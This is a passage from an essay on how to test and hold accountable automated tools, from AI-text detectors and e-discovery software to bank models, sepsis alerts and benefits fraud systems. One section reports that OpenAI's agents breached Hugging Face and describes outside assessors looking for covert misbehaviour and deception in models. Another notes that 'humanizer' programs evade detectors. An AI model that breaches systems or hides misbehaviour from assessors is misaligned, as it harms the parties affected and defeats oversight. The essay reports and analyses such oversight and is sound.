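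Pangram cuts a paper into stretches of text called windows and gives each one a probability that it contains AI-generated text. If the probability is above 0.75, it flags the window. The paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags, so a paper with 50 windows, 45 of them flagged, scores 0.9. The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

| Score | Other evidence | What the chairs did | Papers |
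|---|---|---|---:|
| 0.9 or more | None | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 77 |
| 0.8 or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another paper rejected in this way | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 79 |
| 0.5 or more | The authors declared that they had used no AI, or declared nothing | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 22 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Asked for evidence by 15 June | 123 |

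By default a window is 250 to 350 words long, and with these windows 28.2% of submissions scored 1.0. The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a long window because of a few AI-written sentences, so they also tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. They tested these on ten position papers written by ChatGPT. With 100-word windows, all ten scored at least 0.7 and seven scored at least 0.9. With 50-word windows, none reached 0.9. The chairs settled on 100 words, which reduced the share of submissions scoring 0.9 or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

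To check for false alarms, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing whose papers resemble position papers. All of them predate ChatGPT, and all scored below 0.5. The chairs also took a 100-word passage from each of ten of these papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, which the policy clearly allowed, but did flag those that AI had written.

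### What those tests could prove

The detector flagged none of the 159 clean papers, so by the rule of three its false alarm rate is probably no higher than about 1.9%. Only human-written papers can be wrongly flagged. If the 668 papers that the chairs left alone were all human-written, a rate of 1.9% would mean about 13 wrongful flags among the 301 papers they acted on, so the detector was probably right about the great majority of those. The chairs also cited audits putting the false alarm rate below 0.1%, but a control would need about 3,000 clean papers with no false alarms to support that figure by itself.

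The published control also tested a different procedure from the one the chairs used. The 159 papers went through Pangram with its default windows, whereas the chairs based their decisions on windows of about 100 words. This difference could raise or lower the rate of false alarms. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Pangram's chief executive said that the detector can make mistakes, particularly when it has little writing to evaluate, so it may misjudge more windows when they are short. But a paper reaches 0.8 only if Pangram flags four windows in five, and scattered mistakes would rarely add up to that unless something about the author's style misled the detector throughout the paper. Running the same 159 papers again with 100-word windows would have been an easy way to measure the effect.

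A false alarm rate measured under one decision rule doesn't carry over to another, because small changes in the rule can change the rate a great deal. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false alarm rates for Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram's rate was much higher when text it labelled "mixed" also counted as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose only a little with that change, but about tenfold when its lower-confidence labels also counted.

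The best independent evidence on human-written text favours the chairs. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran the same version of Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. It labelled one as AI-generated, a rate of 0.02%, with a 95% interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%. These were scientific abstracts rather than argumentative papers, and Pangram classified each one directly instead of adding up windows. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that Pangram often flags text written without AI. The company reports no false alarms on conference papers from before 2022, but acknowledges that some of those papers were in its training data, so those can't count towards the 3,000.

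The evidence is much weaker for authors who used AI in ways the policy allowed. For each permitted use, none of the ten passages tested was wrongly flagged, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 26%. Combining the proofreading and copy-editing tests doesn't give 20 independent cases, because both used the same ten passages. The chairs acknowledged that ten was a small number. Their figure is also a rate for passages, not papers. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of the windows in every lightly edited paper, no paper would reach 0.5, but if the false alarms fell mostly on a quarter of the papers, many could be rejected. Because the test used only one passage from each paper, it can't show which pattern occurs.

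A larger experiment, reported in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher rate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refined published abstracts, and a slightly older version of Pangram flagged 64% of the 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of the 336 from 2023 to 2025. If the true rate were 64%, ten clean passages in a row would happen about once in 30,000 attempts, so luck can't explain the gap between this and the chairs' results. The most likely explanation is the editing, because Gemini was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond fixing spelling or the odd awkward phrase. An author could reasonably call such work copy-editing, and the chairs classed heavy copy-editing as borderline. Together, the two studies suggest that the risk of a wrongful flag depends on where an author and the chairs draw the line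 on acceptable editing, and ten passages are too few to measure that risk.

The experiment also shows why subgroups matter. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older abstracts before Gemini refined them, which puts a ceiling of about 1% on its overall false-alarm rate. Only 74 of those abstracts were about theology, so the ceiling for theology is about 4%. Among the recent, unaltered abstracts, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 24% in political science but only 2% in chemistry. Nobody knows how many of these abstracts were written with AI, so the flags aren't confirmed false alarms. But position papers presumably resemble political science more than chemistry, so a control drawn from technical papers would not have been enough.

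### Reasons, objections and appeals

The chairs argued that AI-written text is often slick but can stray from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to do checking the authors should have done. They accepted that some people use AI carefully, but readers can't tell who does, and the chairs thought it wrong to leave the research community with the work of trying to find out. They therefore placed the burden of proof on authors, who had known the policy when they submitted.

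The main objection from research on detectors is that a score is evidence about a text's wording, not about who did the thinking, which is what matters for misconduct. Karr and colleagues conclude that detector scores should not serve as standalone evidence of misconduct, but the chairs rejected 77 papers on the score alone. In the same experiment, fewer than 4% of the AI-altered abstracts were still flagged after being processed by a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. An honest author who lets AI polish a draft may thus be more likely to be flagged than a dishonest one who uses a humanizer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written if AI had polished them. At a large conference, that would mean hundreds of wrongful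 accusations.

Some of the chairs' supporting evidence was also weaker than it looked. They rejected a paper at 0.8 instead of 0.9 if its author had other rejected papers. But if the detector wrongly flags one paper because of its author's style, it will probably wrongly flag all of that author's papers, so a second flag adds much less than independent evidence would. An author's false declaration that they used no AI is better evidence, but only once somebody knows it is false.

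The 123 authors who could appeal had to supply a version history showing the paper before AI edits, right after them and as submitted, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no substance. People who wrote their papers without AI would have no versions from before and after AI edits, though the chairs said they might accept equivalents. The chairs do not appear to have published how many appeals succeeded. That number would help estimate the false alarm rate, but only roughly. Authors who kept poor records would fail whether or not they had broken the rules, and some might withdraw instead of appealing. The number would also exclude the 178 authors who had no ordinary right of appeal.

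So many submissions appeared to break the policy that the chairs had good reason to use a detector, and they tested theirs more carefully than many institutions do. They would have done better to start by deciding how many wrongful rejections they could accept. Researchers whose work Chicago Booth describes recommend that an institution first set a cap on false alarms, such as 0.5% of human-written texts, and then compare detectors under that cap. For this track, 0.5% would be about five papers, and the chairs would need to test about 600 clean papers to show that a detector met the cap. Until they had a control of that size with the right windows, and a much larger test of permitted editing, they could have given all 301 authors the right to reply.

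None of this measures how many AI-written papers the detector missed. The chairs' ten ChatGPT papers are too few for a precise estimate, since catching seven of ten is compatible with a true catch rate from 35% to 93%. The rate also depends on which model the author used. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed most abstracts rewritten by one recent model from Meta.

### Sampling what the software discarded

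Lawyers have a practical way to estimate what a tool misses. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have millions of emails to search. For more than a decade, lawyers have used technology-assisted review, in which software learns from documents they have labelled and then picks out others that seem relevant. Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set, and they read only a random sample of it to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. The share of the null set that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

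Suppose a tool goes through a million documents and marks 100,000 of them as relevant. Lawyers read these and find that 70,000 truly are. They then read 1,500 of the 900,000 discards and find 15 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 1%. If the sample is typical, the tool discarded about 9,000 relevant documents, and its recall, or catch rate, is

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{70{,}000}{70{,}000 + 900{,}000 \times \frac{15}{1{,}500}} = \frac{70{,}000}{79{,}000} \approx 89\%$$

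Fifteen is a small count, so the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, which corresponds to between about 5,000 and 14,800 missed documents and recall between roughly 83% and 93%. If the sample had contained no relevant documents, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be an elusion rate of 0.2%, or 1,800 missed documents.

The benefits office can do the same calculation. If its sample of 3,400 passed claims contains the expected 11 faulty ones, the 95% interval for the number of faulty claims missed runs from about 150 to 540, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 76% to 92%. With one year's sample, the office can identify a useless tool but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

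*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a January order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, gives a detailed version of the test. A party that used software had to draw three random samples: 500 documents it had identified as relevant, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. It then mixed all 3,000 and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case but not which sample each document came from. A reviewer who knows that the software excluded a document may be inclined to reject it too. The second sample matters because human reviewers also reject relevant documents, and the order's recall formula counts their mistakes along with the software's. A party that used no software had to pass the same kind of test, with 2,500 documents from those that human reviewers had rejected.

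The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't treat any number as decisive. The parties also had to look at what the review missed. The loss is small if the 15 relevant documents in the example are copies of emails that the other side already has. But if one of them is the only record of a price-fixing meeting, recall of 89% doesn't make up for missing it, and the sample suggests that the discards could contain hundreds more like it.

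The test covers only documents that reach the software. Lawyers often run keyword searches first, and the Illinois order treated the collection left after such searches as complete. If keywords had already removed a fifth of the relevant documents in the example, recall for the whole process would be about 71% rather than 89%. A sample of the software's discards would not reveal this loss, so the test also needs a sample of the documents the keywords removed.

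### How courts have treated the test

Courts generally let a party choose its own software, but they disagree about how much of the testing it must share. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the other side reasonably believed something was missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents that the search didn't return. Their request makes sense, because a party that hasn't seen those documents often can't know what they contain.

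The question is more pressing now that language models can replace the lawyer who used to read what the software selected. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in California on 30 June 2026. LinkedIn used 25 search terms to narrow the collection, then had Relativity aiR, a review tool built on generative AI, make the final decisions on relevance while people checked samples. The plaintiffs didn't dispute that a model could do this, so the court didn't have to rule on it. The court refused their request for the elusion estimates because they had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents they had received. It also allowed the search terms, noting that the plaintiffs had not claimed they were too narrow.

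The refusal is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the test. Relevant documents that the model discards leave no visible gap, and the elusion estimate is the usual way to find out whether there are many. The court was reasonably concerned about cost, since lawyers can argue endlessly about each other's methods, but LinkedIn was already checking samples, so reporting the result would have added little expense. As DLA Piper (2026) notes, companies may still measure recall and elusion to defend their reviews. The decision is evidence that a court will accept a language model in this role, but it contains no figures on how well the model performed.

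Other courts have let the opposing party see more of the process. Berman and colleagues report that two days after *Schulte*, a court in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked as irrelevant. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, a court in a 2025 case let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity to check their lawyers' decisions about relevance.

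The surest way to get the figures is to agree on them before the review starts. In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties accepted an order in July 2026 that requires each side to disclose the AI model it uses, its version and the instructions given to it. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) gives the terms for testing the discards. The sample must be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents by the usual formula. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

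A tool can meet that limit and still miss many relevant documents. In the example with a million documents, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of only 72%. In a collection where 3% of the documents are relevant, a tool could discard the entire collection and still meet the limit. The parties would do better to set a minimum for recall as well.

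## Who should run the test?

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the company kept the only estimates of how many relevant documents its review had missed. Like the plaintiffs, a benefits office that buys software often lacks independent figures. Its figures come from the people who built the tool, the firm that sells it or the manager who wants to use it, all of whom gain from a good result.

Builders know the tool best, so they are the right people to trace a fault. But when they test it, they tend to check only what they thought of when they wrote it. If it never occurred to them that a self-employed plumber may earn nothing for two months and then £6,000 in a week, neither the design nor the test will cover such cases. Draft Annex 22 would keep a model's developers away from its test data. A seller also wants sales, and can mislead without lying by running trials at five offices and advertising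 the best two.

The manager is harder to suspect, because she works for the office and wants it to handle claims properly. But if the tool fails, she will have 100,000 claims to check and enough staff for 10,000. Suppose she marks a random sample of 3,400 claims that the tool passed. A checker has found 30 that seem to contain serious errors, which is the limit in the office's stopping rule. The manager reviews them and decides that 12 of the errors are really minor, such as a rent figure that is a month out of date. She can defend each decision, but together they raise the estimated catch rate from 67% to 77%, and the tool stays on. She probably would not have reviewed the minor errors to see whether any were serious.

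### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who use a model may earn more when its estimates are optimistic. In April 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on managing this risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

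SR 11-7 asked banks for "effective challenge", which meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people needed the right incentives, competence and influence. The guidance also warned that managers are less likely to question a model's result when it benefits them. It therefore expected validation to come mainly from people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the testing if someone independent critically reviewed it.

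Any institution could use independent challenge, which means testing and criticism by people who did not build, sell or choose the tool and who can block its use. The power to block it matters most when the institution has no alternative, because everyone else then wants the tool to be approved.

On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes effective challenge as the work of people with expertise, sufficient independence and enough standing to bring about change. Validation still generally comes before a model's first use, and monitoring continues after approval. Validation covers the model's design and compares its outputs with what later happened. A bank should also validate the models it buys, or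 have an outside party do so, even if the vendor won't share the code.

The new guidance puts less weight on who does the work. It says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly reasonable, since a separate validation department can approve models without proper scrutiny as easily as anyone else. But an outsider can quickly find out whom a tester reports to, whereas judging the rigour of a review may mean repeating much of it. The new guidance also drops the warning about managers who don't question convenient results, and says only that managers may raise questions, particularly when results are unexpected.

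SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if, for example, it has an urgent business need. The bank should then consider the model's limitations more carefully, tell the relevant people about them and set controls, such as limits on use. These would be good terms for a provisional authorisation if they included a deadline and specified who decides that a need is urgent. Under SR 11-7, control staff could grant temporary exceptions, subject to limits and a timetable for finishing the validation. A bank following the new guidance could instead let the manager who needs the model decide that the need is urgent.

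The supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face criticism just for departing from it, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out their own controls for these systems. For now, a bank has more detailed guidance for an old credit-scoring formula than for a language model that reads its loan applications. The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but such a request only gathers comments and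 would not itself fill the gap.

### What outsiders found in the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, had told its customers that its sepsis model had a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83. Discrimination here is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* and found a discrimination of 0.63. In the same test, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

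The timing of the scores probably explains much of the gap. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined about 77,000 stays at the same hospitals. Discrimination was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance with only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The seller of a warning system can easily overlook this problem, which matters a great deal to a doctor who needs the warning.

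The 2021 result comes from a test of the first version of the model at one group of hospitals, on patients from 2018 and 2019. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

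Even the original version may have helped in some settings. In a randomised trial that Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022, an emergency department in Cleveland showed the alerts to doctors and pharmacists for about half of the patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. This is compatible with the Michigan findings, because a weak predictor can still speed up treatment if a pharmacist acts on its alerts. But neither hospital could have used Epic's original figures to predict how the model would perform on its own wards.

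### Valid in general and valid here

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), offers a useful way to separate these questions. The council judged methods such as matching fingerprints or marks on bullets by two standards. The first, foundational validity, requires studies showing that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with known error rates. The second, validity as applied, requires that the particular examiner can apply the method reliably and did so in the case before the court.

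Fingerprint comparison met the foundational test, but with higher error rates than jurors might expect. PCAST put the upper limit for false matches at 1 in 306 in a study linked to the FBI and 1 in 18 in one by a Miami police laboratory. (These limits are like those from the rule of three.) Firearms comparison fell short because PCAST found only one study with a suitable design. PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee such studies, and several separate groups to reach similar results. It did not accept long professional experience as a substitute for these studies.

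Prosecutors and the Justice Department objected that PCAST had set its criteria too narrowly and disregarded other research. They were right that other kinds of studies can be informative, but a court that wants to know how often examiners wrongly declare a match needs studies that give examiners samples with known answers and count the mistakes.

The distinction also helps divide the work of testing. A national laboratory could establish once, for every benefits office, that a program can compare payslips with claim forms. But each office has to test the program on its own claims to find out whether it copes with the blurred scans and seasonal workers of that particular town. Local testing is even more important when hospitals follow Epic's advice to train the model on local patients, because each hospital then has a slightly different model.

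### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only with the permission of the company that built it. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Both companies then negotiated over what the assessors could publish. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express, that the companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

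Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own terms, while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will examine. In every case the company grants the access. The other terms vary:

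| Assessor | What the company lets it examine | What the company can remove | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrowly defined material; METR can question the cuts in public | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | What Anthropic approves |
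| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, to look for covert misbehaviour | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Confidential information | Its own findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, and the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar faults | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Its own report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
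| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Confidential information | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR had already published a separate study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under older terms. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

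Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, then asked for the full report. The company refused on 4 December in a letter by White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, who accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but Byrne's argument seems right, because a forum that can't examine the evidence can only decide whether to trust the assessor.

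One reason to trust METR is that it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the six-week pilot, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

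The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

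Other researchers complained about the limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

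Time also limits what assessors can do. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they disclosed that they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The assessors were themselves relying on an automated tool, so the same questions apply to it.

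### Who pays, and who can stop the work?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which means they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A consultancy that hopes for years of further work has a reason to avoid a damning report, even if the client never mentions it.

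The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, extends the idea to more companies. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. The pledge alone doesn't entitle auditors to see particular records or publish their findings. Unless future standards prevent it, companies that choose and pay their auditors will also largely decide what those auditors can see and publish.

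By the standard of bank supervision, the assessors have plenty of expertise but vary in independence. METR at Anthropic is the most independent because it sees nearly as much as the company's own risk staff and can publish an unwelcome conclusion. Goodfire is the least independent because its work mainly serves the researchers whose models it examines. Under the published terms, no assessor can stop a training run or a release, so these arrangements provide valuable, informed outside scrutiny but fall short of independent challenge.

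Only a law could give assessors access that a company can't withdraw. Byrne's committee has called for one, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a regulator that can require independent verification of safety claims and delay or ban a system's use.

### What the benefits office can insist on

The benefits office can insist on a test without a new law, because it can refuse to buy the software. Before it signs, it can require a contract term that lets a tester of its choice run the software on the office's own claims and publish the results without the vendor's approval. The vendor has much less reason to agree to this once the contract is signed.

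The tester could come from the national audit office or from the statistics team of another department. Two benefits offices that use different tools could also test each other's, which would cost little. If the office hires a firm, it should pay the same fee whatever the result and choose a firm that doesn't want to install the tool.

The tester should draw the sample and mark each claim against a written definition of a serious error, without knowing whether the tool flagged it. She should report to the official who answers to the parliamentary committee, and the authorisation should lapse unless the tester agrees to renew it. If that official overrules her, the committee should receive the reasons in writing. The manager knows which claims are strange, so she can suggest cases that the tester might not think of. She can also argue that 12 of the 30 errors were minor, but someone who doesn't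 have to clear the queue should decide.

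## Who answers when the tool is wrong?

Even a well-tested tool makes mistakes. Suppose the benefits office stops a cleaner's payments because its software matched her to the wages of another woman with the same name and date of birth. An officer with 40 files to clear that day confirmed the flag. When the cleaner complains, nobody restores her money. With some justification, the officer blames the software, the manager blames the officer, and the vendor cites a contract that makes the office responsible for checking every match.

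*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, identifies four barriers to accountability. One, which she called "many hands", is that so many people design, build, buy and run a system that no single person's conduct seems to explain the harm. A second is that people treat bugs as a natural hazard of software. A third is that they blame the computer and inquire no further. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do. Nissenbaum accepted that large programs will contain bugs, but she wanted explicit standards of care so that people could tell an unavoidable fault from a careless one.

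When an automated tool fails, an institution may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they rarely did so. They made serious errors, but the label "pilot error" drew attention away from a design that handed them control only when conditions became difficult.

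The officer with 40 files is in a similar position. Blaming her would be fair if she had ignored a letter from the cleaner's employer. But the manager who set her daily quota and whoever accepted a match on name and birthday had more influence over the result.

### What an office needs before it can answer

The office needs a named official who is responsible for the tool and has the power to switch it off. Without one, staff may notice that the software confuses people who share a name, and the office may keep using it for months while departments discuss whose decision it is. The official can delegate some decisions but can't pass the responsibility to the vendor. British auditors who use AI likewise remain responsible for the audit under the FRC's guidance.

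Records must show which version of the software ran, what data it used, what the officer saw on her screen and what she did. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the wage data, the matching rule or the officer's check. The British Post Office once supplied its branches with accounting software called Capture. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish's account that, when he first raised faults in Capture, the Post Office had no information on the system, so campaigners and former users had to piece the details together.

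The cleaner also needs reasons she can dispute. "Our system identified a discrepancy" gives her nothing to reply to. If the letter lists the employer, the months and the amount, she can answer that she has never worked there.

Her appeal should go to someone who can look at the original evidence and make a new decision. If the appeal officer assumes the match is correct and checks only whether the office followed its procedure, he will repeat the mistake. He may also repeat it if he reports to the manager whose figures would suffer if her appeal succeeded.

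Finally, the office has to restart the cleaner's payments and compensate her for the harm it caused, since she may have borrowed money at high interest or lost her home. It should also search for other people harmed by the same matching rule, because otherwise it will correct only the cases of those who complained. Having to pay compensation also gives the office a reason to look for its mistakes.

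### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two differed, MiDAS could open a fraud case, decide it and impose a penalty without human involvement.

Some of the differences came from the system's own arithmetic. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described a practice called income spreading, in which MiDAS divided a worker's pay evenly over a quarter. Suppose she earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Spread evenly, her pay comes to about $460 a week, so she would appear to have hidden wages in the seven weeks when she earned nothing.

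MiDAS sent people in this position a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and, facing a federal lawsuit, reviewed its past decisions. An initial review covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% of them were wrong. A wider review covered 62,784 fraud findings. The computer had made 40,195 of these alone, and 85% of those were wrong. A person had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were false. The agency was reviewing its own work, but it had no obvious motive to exaggerate its errors. Human involvement seems to have reduced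 errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, an office whose fraud findings are wrong 44% of the time should not be making them.

Redress came slowly. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants in 2022, about seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Why few appeals prove little

The number of people who appeal against wrong decisions depends on how many wrong decisions there are and on how many of those affected manage to appeal. A low appeal rate, which managers often cite as evidence that decisions are sound, can therefore also mean that few people were able to appeal. In Michigan, people who never saw the accusation could not contest it in time. Others may not understand the letter, or may be ill, afraid of the authorities or unable to find a lawyer for a dispute over £300.

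Suppose two benefits offices each correctly refuse 1,530 faulty claims a year, and only people whom they have wrongly refused ever appeal:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sound claims wrongly refused | 500 | 50 |
| Share of those claimants who appeal | 5% | 50% |
| Appeals received | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong refusals expected among 200 that nobody appealed | about 47 | about 3 |

Office A makes ten times as many mistakes, but both offices receive 25 appeals. The success rate of appeals doesn't show how often each office is wrong either. Only people with good cases appealed, so every appeal would succeed at both offices, even though most of the refusals at both were correct.

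To tell the two apart, an independent officer has to draw a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and decide them again, as in the table's last row. Appeals are still useful for finding particular faults. If three of the 25 come from people who share a name with someone else, the office can check whether the tool is confusing people with the same name.

### The Post Office and the burden of proof

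From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office interpreted their contracts as making them liable for any shortfall. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, then often accused them of theft or false accounting. The Morning Star reports that prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015.

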